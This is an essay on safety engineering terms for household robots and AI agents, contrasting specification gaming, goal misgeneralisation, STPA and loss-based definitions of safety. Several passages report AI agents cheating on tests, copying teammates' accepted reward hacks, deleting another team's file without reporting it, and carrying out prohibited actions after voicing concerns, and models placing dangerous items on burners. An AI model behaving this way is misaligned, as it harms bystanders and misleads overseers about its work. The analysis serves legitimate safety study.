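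The term "functional insufficiency" is less prominent outside the car industry. ISO and the IEC are preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety for use across industries. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards. The published scope does not mention functional insufficiency. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

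The standard closest to the household robot is ISO 13482, on the safety of service robots. The published edition dates from 2014, and ISO registered the final draft of a second edition for formal approval on 24 July 2025. The abstract of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* mentions functional safety and physical contact between robots and people, but not functional insufficiency. A maker can still use the method in ISO 21448 to analyse a robot like the one in case 4 for functional insufficiencies, but it would have to replace the road scenarios with kitchen ones and decide for itself whether a burnt house counts as harm.

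## Actions the robot chooses for itself

In case 4, the specification lacked a rule about hot surfaces. In case 5, the planner worked out the steps itself, so no procedure had a line missing. A planner can combine a few permitted movements in more ways than anyone can examine. For example, 20 possible movements allow 64 million different sequences of six.

### How a correct planner chooses the curtains

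Suppose the planner compares three places for the heater and all its estimates are accurate. The last two columns show a cost that includes the danger of fire.

| Place for the heater | Minutes to warm the room | Chance of fire | Cost if λ = 10,000 | Cost if λ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the floor | 24 | 1 in 100,000 | 24.1 | 25 |
| A metre from the curtains | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 21 | 30 |
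| Against the curtains | 16 | 1 in 50 | 216 | 2,016 |

The planner in case 5 has a single objective, to warm the room as soon as possible. It therefore compares only how many minutes each option would take, and chooses the curtains. An engineer who checked this choice against the objective would find nothing wrong with it.

To take account of fire, the designers could have the planner minimise

cost = T + λp

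where T is the time in minutes, p is the probability of a fire, and λ is the number of extra minutes people would wait to prevent one fire. If λ is 10,000, about a week, the best place is a metre from the curtains. If it is 100,000, about ten weeks, the best place is the middle of the floor.

The designers would not need a precise value of λ to prevent this fire. The planner would put the heater a metre from the curtains, rather than against them, whenever λ is more than 4/(0.02 − 0.0001), or about 201 minutes, and most owners would accept a delay of three and a half hours to prevent a kitchen fire. However, the designers would need good estimates of p. If the planner misclassified the curtains as a metal blind and estimated the risk of fire at 1 in 100,000, it would again put the heater against them. The new term also covers only fire, so the planner could still stretch the heater's cable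 across a dark doorway, where someone could trip over it.

A planner that examines more plans can produce a worse outcome, because it is more likely to find one that scores well for a reason its designers never considered. A weaker planner that checked only the first two places would have put the heater a metre from the curtains.

### Side effects, gaming and misgeneralisation

AI researchers have their own terms for such outcomes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a list of "accidents" that Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016. In each, a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. One is the negative side effect, harm to something the objective leaves out. Case 5 is a clear example.

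Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking, which many researchers call specification gaming, as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded it with the game's points, and it learned to circle targets that earned points without ever finishing the race. A household robot would do something similar if its objective were a high thermostat reading and it pushed the heater up against the thermostat, leaving the room cold.

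In goal misgeneralisation, the stated objective is right but the system learns a different one that worked equally well in training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained player often ran past it to the end. Suppose a maker trains a robot with an objective that counts fires as well as minutes, but in simulated rooms where every window has a metal blind. The robot learns to put the heater against the window because that always scores well there, and when it does the same in a home with curtains, it starts a fire.

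In 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described such gaps using three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what people want. The design specification is what engineers use to build the system, such as its objective. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system does. In case 5, the design specification differs from the ideal one. In the example with the blinds, the design specification is right, but the revealed one differs from it.

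These correspond roughly to the sets A, S and P used earlier to compare the readings of failure. However, a rule only divides behaviours into permitted and forbidden, whereas an objective ranks them and the planner chooses the highest-ranked one. An error in ranking two mediocre plans may therefore never cause trouble, but overrating a single dangerous plan can lead the robot to choose it and, for example, start a fire.

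Each of the three AI terms has a counterpart in the older vocabulary.

| Term | Fault | Error | Failure by which reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effect (curtains burn) | Objective leaves out fire | Plan to put the heater against the curtains | Purpose only |
| Specification gaming (thermostat warms, room does not) | Objective measures the wrong thing | Plan to heat the thermostat | Purpose only |
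| Goal misgeneralisation (habit learned with blinds) | Training rooms had no curtains | Plan to put the heater against the window | Both |

The first two are specification faults, one an omission and the other a wrong statement. The third is harder to classify because the objective contains no mistake.

### Why nobody can write the whole goal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective with a contract. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Their example is a seemingly complete promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. It omits that the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop.

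Several of their reasons apply to case 5. People who draft contracts cannot foresee everything, and the designers did not think of a heater against curtains. Drafting takes time and money, as does working out the dangers of every object in a home. Just as contracts leave out conditions that a court could not verify, objectives leave out what engineers do not know how to measure or teach. For example, the robot's camera may not be able to tell cotton from fire-resistant fabric. The parties to a contract may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. A maker that intends to improve its robots' objective through updates similarly leaves gaps to fill later, but until then the robots act on the first version.

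Among people, custom and law fill many of the gaps in instructions. A neighbour asked to warm the room fast would have kept the heater off the curtains without being told. If he had not, few people would accept the excuse that the owner had asked only for speed. The planner in case 5 had only its objective to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that can fill the gaps in an instruction as people do, by drawing on norms outside it.

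The comparison is imperfect because the neighbour has interests of his own, including not getting hurt or blamed, while a robot in principle has whatever goal its designers give it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict of interest arises as soon as the stated objective differs from what people value.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", but they accept that misalignment sometimes results from plain bad drafting. A maker cannot use their conclusion to deny that the gap in case 5 was a fault, because the designers could have included fire even if no designer could have written a complete objective.

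### Faults with no line to correct

An engineer can at least read the objective in case 5 and correct it. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations of tasks, and there may be no document that describes how the arm should behave near a lit candle. The behaviour depends on very many weights, so an engineer cannot correct it by finding and changing a single wrong weight. If a fault has to be a small, replaceable part, as in Bergstra's mechanical conception, such a model may have no faults.

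Chang and colleagues trained three of these models further on 540 demonstrations of household tasks. They had removed every hazardous combination, so babies and lit candles appeared only with harmless objects such as fruit and toy cars. The training made the models better at safe tasks but also more harmful in dangerous scenes.

| Model | Safe tasks completed, before and after | Runs with harm, before and after |
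|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0%, 16.7% | 1.1%, 11.0% |
| π0 | 0.0%, 33.3% | 2.0%, 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.4%, 38.9% | 19.0%, 34.6% |

Harm increased mainly because the models had become better at carrying out instructions. π0.5 was an exception in the fire scenes, where it caused slightly less harm than before (40.4% against 46.5%). None of the demonstrations was wrong, so it is not obvious where the fault lay.

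Engineers can reply that people produce training data and objectives during development, as they do drawings and code, and that all of these can contain faults. The 2004 taxonomy does not limit faults to code. The training data for the three models contained no examples of a robot declining a task. This omission counts as a fault if competent developers would have foreseen the need for such examples. Developers could test whether the omission was the cause by adding examples of refusal, retraining the models and repeating the same scenes.

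This reply is sound, but repairing data is less predictable than repairing code. New training can change any part of a model's behaviour, so testers have to repeat all their earlier tests. The repair may also have little effect. Chang and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety. It caused harm in 20.9% of runs, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary version, and never declined a task by staying still. Its safety training came from a different set of tests, which may explain why the training did not help here.

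Behaviour can also change when nobody alters the data or the weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 software agents based on six AI models. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When they were told that work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

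This result fits the 2004 taxonomy. The teammate's cheat is an external fault, and the agent's tendency to copy it is the vulnerability. An investigator who looked only for a change in the software would miss the cause. Vaid did not test robots, but if a maker let its robots share their fastest ways of warming a room, the plan from case 5 might spread in a similar way.

### Tests in simulated and real kitchens

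The robot in case 5 received a harmless request and could have carried it out safely. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a robot that is told to "cook some food" and completes the task, but creates a fire hazard in the process.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make such mistakes. The models controlled a simulated robot in 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks, such as a bottle of oil standing on the stove or a burner that has to be switched off after cooking. The benchmark checked for safety around each risky step, because a check only at the end would miss a danger that the robot had created and then removed.

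The models received a general reminder to consider hazards. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It took 81.5% of the measures needed after a risky step, such as switching off the burner, but only 16.7% of those needed beforehand, such as moving the oil. Keeping a heater away from curtains is also a measure needed beforehand.

When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of the safety conditions for each task, it met 91.2% of them, up from 61.5%, and completed 67.5% of the tasks safely. They infer that the models' main weakness was noticing hazards, since the better models could mostly deal with a hazard once told about it. When GPT-4o was told to identify the hazards itself before planning, it completed fewer tasks, 53.8%, and the share it completed safely did not change. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

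In other tests, the robot is told to do something dangerous in itself, so the safe response is to refuse. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine designs of robot agent on 750 simulated tasks, 450 of them hazardous. With GPT-4 in control, the most cautious design refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions.

The newer models that Chang and colleagues tested refused more often, but the scenes were different, so the results can't be compared directly. In the fire scenes, the twelve models refused in 27.3% of runs and created the dangerous arrangement in 28.3%. In most of the other runs, they failed at the task for other reasons. The rate of harm was 18% to 24% for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 66.7% for Kimi K3, a model whose weights are public.

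In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five dangerous tasks, using a simulation and a real two-armed robot. One task was to put a can of compressed air, which might explode, on a burner. When a user asked in text for instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When they controlled the simulated robot, they refused only 18% to 25% of the time. On the real robot, six of the models directed the position of the grippers and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three of those six also controlled the joints directly and refused in 41% of 252 trials.

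Failure to identify the objects does not fully explain why the models complied. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues gave the models the same list of objects in text and in control of the simulated robot. The models refused to plan how to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 text samples, but never refused when controlling the robot. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in text. The test has only five tasks, each with a single wording, so the percentages could change considerably with other tasks.

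### Cheating by software agents

An AI model that works on a computer also chooses its own means, and it may damage other people's files in the process. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models doing ordinary computer tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

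Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than specification gaming. It includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free up the space, so the outcome resembles case 5 more than the boat race.

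The rates are approximate. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low cheating rate is also weak evidence of safety in a kitchen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about fifteen times as often. Yet in Chang and colleagues' fire scenes, Gemini 3.8 Flash caused harm in five of 33 runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in six.

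### When a system can recognise the danger

Many of the models in these tests could identify a danger when asked about it, but carried out the dangerous action anyway. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes another set of tests in which many agents also perceived hazards but did not plan around them. It is debatable whether the older dependability terms capture what went wrong.

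Those who want a new term can point out that the robot in case 4 had no rule connecting cloth, heat and fire, whereas a robot run by one of the newer models can describe that connection when asked. A lack of information therefore does not explain the newer robot's behaviour, and it needs a way to apply what it can already recognise. Reminders sometimes help. When Chang and colleagues told the models that the people and animals in the scenes were living beings, the rate of harm across all scenes fell from 37.4% to 30.4%.

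Sun and colleagues call the problem an "alignment generalization failure" because models that learn to refuse requests in text do not carry this tendency over to controlling a robot. The failure resembles goal misgeneralisation, since the models remain capable in the new setting but do not behave as their developers intended. However, a model that overlooks a pressurised can has not necessarily learned a different goal.

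People make a similar distinction when they judge each other. A guest who puts a can on a burner without knowing it is pressurised has made a mistake, but a guest who knows is reckless. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by whether they were deliberate and whether they resulted from incompetence, but they apply these criteria to the people who build or use a system, so their classification has no category for a machine that identified the danger before it acted.

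Defenders of the older terms can compare the robot to a building whose smoke detector works but is not connected to the sprinklers. Engineers call the missing connection a fault. A robot has a similar fault if its model can assess risks but the assessment does not affect its movements. The error is a plan that ignores the danger, and the robot fails, on the purpose reading, when it puts the can on the burner.

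Defenders can also question whether the models recognised the danger while they were acting. A correct answer to a question about risk shows only that a model can recognise the danger when asked. In 78.6% of the harmful runs in Chang and colleagues' fire scenes, the agent never mentioned the hazard in its notes. The agents wrote these notes after choosing their actions, so the omission does not prove that the danger did not affect their choice, but it does not support a charge of recklessness either.

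In another 19.6% of those runs, the notes showed that the agent had noticed a danger and gone ahead. Some of these agents tried to avoid the danger but did so badly, for instance by planning to keep "a safe gap from the flame". Tests of hacking skills by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, provide clearer evidence. AISI counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the set scope or breaks an explicit rule. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Because a written rule existed, this was a failure on both readings.

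The defenders are right that engineers can call these events failures and look for the fault in the system's development. But the older terms do not distinguish a robot that could not have recognised the danger from one that could, and the two need different repairs. An investigator can record this difference without a new word for failure. After a fire like the one in case 5, she could show the robot's model a picture of the room, ask whether the heater would be safe against the curtains, and compare the answer with the robot's log.

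## Safety as a set of constraints

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as satisfying constraints, such as "the robot must not set anything alight", as do Koopman and Widen. Investigators of the fire in case 4 would find no broken part. Leveson would have them ask what should have kept the towel off the hob and why it did not. Accidents with self-driving cars prompted Koopman and Widen to go further and propose new definitions of safety terms.

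### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a control algorithm and a process model, its current picture of the process. An accident happens when the controllers do not enforce the constraints that would have prevented it. In the kitchen, the planner controls the arm, and the camera and heat sensor supply feedback. The owner controls the planner through her instructions, and the maker controls it through design and updates.

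The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which no part had failed. In one, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as planned, and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the software fired a live one instead.

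The Mars Polar Lander had leg sensors to detect touchdown, so that the software could switch off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) teaches the model using the example of a spacecraft that switches off its thrusters too early, and notes that the software "worked as designed".

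### Running the analysis on case 4

Leveson built a method of hazard analysis on this model, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and work towards the commands that could bring them about. For case 4, the analysis might go like this:

| Step | Result for case 4 |
|---|---|
| Loss | Fire injures someone or damages the house |
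| Hazard | Robot leaves something that can burn touching a hot surface |
| System constraint | Robot must not leave anything that can burn touching a hot surface |
| Unsafe control action | Planner orders the arm to put a towel on the hob while the hob is hot |
| Controller constraint | Planner must not give that order while the hob is hot |
| Loss scenario | The placement rule considers distance and room but not heat, so the planner chooses the hob |

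A hazard here is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. If the hob is outside the system, a lit hob alone is not a hazard, because the robot's designers can control where the robot leaves a towel but not whether the hob is lit. Analysts invert the hazard to get the constraint. They can add a second constraint for when prevention does not work, for example that the robot must detect a towel on a hot surface and remove it. The robot in case 4 could have satisfied this second constraint before the towel caught fire, since its heat sensor worked.

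Analysts look for four kinds of unsafe control action. The controller may omit a necessary command, as when the program in case 2 does not switch off the iron. It may give a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, as in case 4. It may give a command at the wrong time, such as a command to put a towel on the hob before the hob has cooled. Or a continuous action may stop too soon or last too long, as when a robot presses an iron on a shirt for a minute.

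In the last step, the analyst asks why the controller would act this way, and the handbook's list of reasons separates the household fires quite well. Case 2 is a flawed implementation of the specified control algorithm. In case 3, incorrect feedback gives the planner a false process model, in which the hob is cold. In case 4, "the specified control algorithm is flawed". Case 5 could also be a flawed algorithm, because the planner's objective leaves out fire, or an inadequate process model, because the planner does not predict how hot the curtains will get. No command caused the battery fire in case 1, but STAMP also covers broken parts, which designers can control with barriers or backups.

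Calling an algorithm "flawed" requires much the same judgement as calling it faulty, but analysts make that judgement last, after establishing that the command is dangerous. They can add a constraint without first agreeing on whether the robot failed.

### What a fault tree would miss

An analyst drawing a fault tree for "towel burns on hob" might include a heat sensor that reads cold, an arm that drops the towel and a planner that crashes. If every box has to be a failure with a known probability, the tree cannot include a planner that correctly applies a bad rule. In his MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas lists flawed requirements among the accident causes that fault trees overlook.

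This limit comes partly from how people use fault trees. With the 1981 handbook's "command fault", an analyst can already trace a harmful order back to its source. Leveson praises a fault tree for TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, as "the most complete I have seen in my 35 years in safety engineering". Its makers included detailed human and software behaviour because they did not require a probability for every box. She maintains that STPA would still find scenarios that this tree left out.

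Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods did, found many more, and cost much less. Independent evidence is more mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS using STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the ways each component might fail. They found a larger number of distinct software safety requirements with STPA, which is encouraging for case 4, where the designers missed such a requirement. But STPA took inexperienced analysts longer, contrary to the claim that it costs less.

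In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system and got results similar to those of their earlier STPA of the same system. The comparison was qualitative and covered only one system, so it does not refute Leveson and Thomas, but it suggests that a careful analyst can find many of the same problems with the older FMEA.

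Researchers have since applied STPA to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) allows a controller to be a team of people or an agent based on a language model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an unsafe control action can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly. The planner in case 5 is a simple example of this.

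### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, base their proposal on what happened when companies put driverless cars on public roads. In one accident, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. The company portrayed the accident as a freak event. Koopman and Widen answer that a vehicle should not move until it has located a person it has just hit.

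Other incidents involved no crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that these cases had injured anyone, but they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies. Robotaxis also stopped in large groups and blocked streets, in one case reportedly because concertgoers elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network.

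A household robot could cause the same kind of trouble. Stopping when it detects something it cannot handle is usually cautious, but if it stops in a narrow hallway during a fire, it may block the firefighters.

### Four gaps in the old definitions

Koopman and Widen identify four demands on autonomous vehicles that a human driver used to meet and that existing definitions of safety cover poorly.

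Autonomous vehicles work in an open world, where designers cannot list everything the vehicles will encounter. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothes, a vehicle may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

Autonomous robots also have to enforce their own limits. For example, a vehicle's safety argument may hold only in dry weather. In a sudden downpour, a human driver can slow down or stop, but a driverless vehicle has to detect that it has left the conditions its designers planned for and respond reasonably.

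Each vehicle joins what Koopman and Widen call an ad hoc system of systems, which includes traffic, roadworks and the emergency services. The vehicle's designers control little of this system and probably cannot analyse every danger in it. Koopman and Widen suggest constraining the vehicle's behaviour. For example, it might have to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if its software estimates no risk of collision.

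Some constraints come from law and ethics and may reduce the overall benefit. Koopman and Widen imagine vehicles that halve total road deaths but double the deaths of pedestrians. Where 100 people would have died, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would now die, including 40 pedestrians. Many people would object to such vehicles even though 50 fewer people die. Similarly, the rolling stops that Tesla disabled might conceivably have prevented some rear-end collisions, but the company had programmed its cars to break the law.

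### The new definitions

Koopman and Widen base their definitions on loss, whereas ISO 26262 bases its definitions on malfunctioning behaviour. The "safety case" in the last row is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its safety constraints.

| Term | Definition, in brief | Consequence for the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the system itself and harmful effects on society | A burnt kitchen counts even if nobody is hurt |
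| Risk | Probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders | Repeated fires in one type of home can matter more than their number suggests |
| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on other aspects of the system | The neighbour can have a say, though she is not a user |
| Acceptable | Meets all safety constraints, as a safety case shows | The maker has to show this with evidence |

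None of these definitions mentions a malfunction or a departure from design intent. An analyst can therefore record the fires in cases 4 and 5 as losses without first deciding whether the robot failed. Koopman and Widen also avoid using "safe" on its own and prefer to write that a system "has acceptable safety".

*What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) repeats these definitions and describes safety as satisfying several constraints at once, rather than minimising risk. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) compares the car industry's usual standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want food they can eat. Koopman's talk *Embodied AI Safety* extends the approach to drones and other AI in physical systems.

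### Constraints before optimisation

In the essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman borrows the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for finding a solution that meets every threshold of acceptability. His thresholds for self-driving cars include causing no more harm overall than human drivers, not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and obeying road rules except where a departure is justified. A car that misses one threshold is unacceptable, however well it does on the others. He told Autonomous Vehicle International that once a system meets them all, its makers may optimise whatever they like, including profit.

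The heater in case 5 illustrates how this differs from weighing every risk against a benefit. Instead of adding the danger of fire to a cost, the designers could have the planner

minimise T, subject to p ≤ p_max

where T is the time to warm the room, p is the probability of a fire and p_max is the highest probability people will accept. Using the earlier estimates, if p_max is 1 in 5,000, the planner puts the heater a metre from the curtains. If it is 1 in 50,000, the heater goes in the middle of the floor. Under the earlier cost formula with λ at 10,000, the planner would accept a 1-in-50 chance of fire for any plan that saved more than about 200 minutes. Under the constraint, no saving of time would be enough.

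Someone still has to choose p_max, and people may disagree about it as much as they would about λ. Constraints can also conflict, so that no design meets them all. One of Koopman's proposed constraints is that self-driving cars should not increase the total risk of transport, for example by leading people to travel more miles. A reader objected in a comment that extra journeys may be worth some extra risk, arguing that strictly enforcing a 40 mph limit on motorways would also prevent crashes, but society probably would not and should not accept it.

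### Complete enough before release?

Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448 deals with incomplete requirements and allows for improvement after release. They object to its assumption that developers can make a specification complete enough to remove unreasonable risk before the first vehicle goes on sale. They doubt this is always possible, because dangers may have a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which much of the total risk comes from a large number of rare events.

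Suppose household robots face 1,000 different dangers, each of which arises once in a million tasks. Together, they arise once in 1,000 tasks. In 100,000 test tasks, a maker can expect to encounter about

1,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000) ≈ 95

of them. If it fixes all 95, the others will still arise about once in 1,100 tasks, so the testing has hardly helped. A single danger that arose once in 1,000 tasks would almost certainly have shown up, and one repair would have removed it.

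A defender of ISO 21448 can reply that the standard requires a sufficiently low residual risk, not a perfect specification, and that analysis can reveal dangers before they occur. The complaint applies better to the many unusual combinations of objects in homes than to the missing rule in case 4, because a hot hob is a well-known danger. Koopman and Widen prefer the approach of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows for substantial uncertainty at release and requires makers to monitor safety and gather feedback from the field.

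### The missing rule as a missing constraint

Constraints have to be written down too. If the designers in case 4 did not think of a rule about hot surfaces, they might not have thought of a constraint about them either. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts can derive constraints straightforwardly by inverting hazards. This method produces no constraint for a hazard the analyst overlooks.

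STPA does not remove this problem. Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but the types cover only the ways a command can be dangerous, not the circumstances that make it so. An analyst who knows that putting down a towel may be dangerous still has to think of the hob. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards identified by a more detailed version. That version also covered the development process and the finer workings of the machine-learning components, but it was more complex and took longer.

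STPA starts from losses, which are much easier to list than dangerous situations. Almost anyone asked what a household robot must not do would mention burning the house down. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with no more than about seven to ten broad hazards. A broad constraint such as "the robot must not set anything alight" covers setting fire to a towel or the curtains, even if nobody has thought of either case.

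The planner cannot apply such a constraint until designers turn it into something more specific, and they may leave a gap in doing so. For example, they might forbid putting cloth on hot hobs but forget to forbid putting heaters near curtains. The broad constraint is still useful because, if it belongs to the specification, the maker cannot defend the robot in case 5 by pointing out that no rule mentioned curtains. A maker that had to show before the sale that its robot met this constraint would also have a reason to test it with heaters.

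*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) applies Koopman and Widen's view of constraints to complex systems in general. McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a company that certifies ships and other technology, and developed their method on a self-steering ferry. They write constraints as contracts, each with a guarantee and the assumptions under which it must hold. Suppose a contract guarantees that the planner will keep cloth off hot hobs, assuming that the heat sensor reads correctly. In case 3, that assumption is false, so the planner did not violate the contract, and investigators should look at the sensor. In case 4, nobody wrote the guarantee. They concede that "the specifications themselves will be uncertain", and treat this uncertainty as a source of risk that engineers have to look for and reduce.

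### Revising the constraints

Another reply is that the list of constraints need not be complete at the start, because engineers keep revising it. If analysts find a dangerous command that matches no hazard on their list, they add a hazard. If a hazard occurs during use, Leveson wants a complete review of the safety engineering process, even if there was no accident. A single towel left on a hot hob would call for such a review, even if it didn't catch fire.

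Leveson admits that a review after the event may come too late to prevent a loss. She therefore recommends recording the assumptions behind a design and checking them during use. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had assumed that pilots would follow its advice over conflicting advice from air traffic control, and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had gone a long time without giving this training, and apparently nobody had checked. A robot maker could record the assumption that hobs are off while its robots work, then have the robots report how often they find one hot.

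Koopman and Widen build this kind of revision into their definition of safety engineering, which covers a system's whole life and includes feedback from the field. But a maker may learn of some constraints only after a fire in a customer's kitchen. Revision also requires that the maker be willing to look for violations and that its repairs work. Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses suggests that revision can be slow even when the constraint is well known.

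### The case for keeping settled terms

Critics can object that "safety" becomes vague if it also covers fairness and obedience to the law. A robot could then be "unacceptable" because it starts fires, breaks a noise rule or works badly in small flats. If each maker consults different stakeholders, buyers cannot tell what two claims of acceptable safety have in common. By contrast, fires per million homes are easy to compare if everyone counts them the same way.

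Khlaaf makes a related case for keeping established terms when assessing AI. She adopts the definitions of failure, error and fault in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. She argues that engineers designed their methods around such definitions, so anyone who borrows the methods should also use the words as intended. Otherwise, a company's wording may imply that its system meets established safety standards when the company hasn't done the work needed to meet them, and give people "a false sense of safety".

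One of Khlaaf's main examples is "value alignment", the aim of making AI systems act according to human values. She regards this as a kind of system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. Developers who equate it with safety can conclude that a system is safe because it does what they intended. They could then overlook a fire like the one in case 4.

Khlaaf includes fairness in safety assessments by listing biased output from a language model as a hazard, with a severity and a likelihood like any other. This suggests that the older framework can cover some of what Koopman and Widen want without new definitions. It has more difficulty with patterns across accidents, such as their example in which total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise, because the severity of each accident does not show who bears the risk.

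Koopman and Widen considered keeping the old terms and interpreting them more broadly. They rejected this because a company that cares mainly about compliance has an incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and they think a standard should state what it means. This argument strongly supports changing a standard's definition of harm if it leaves out burnt kitchens, but it is weaker support for calling every legal and ethical demand a matter of safety. Makers could keep the comparison that critics want by reporting on each constraint separately, for example by listing the number of fires apart from compliance with noise rules.

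The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest. Koopman and Widen's new definitions do not include failure or fault, so engineers could adopt the definitions and still use both words as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 does. Khlaaf warns that fault trees and FMEA do not suit AI-based systems, and names STPA among the methods engineers need for dangers arising from interactions between parts.
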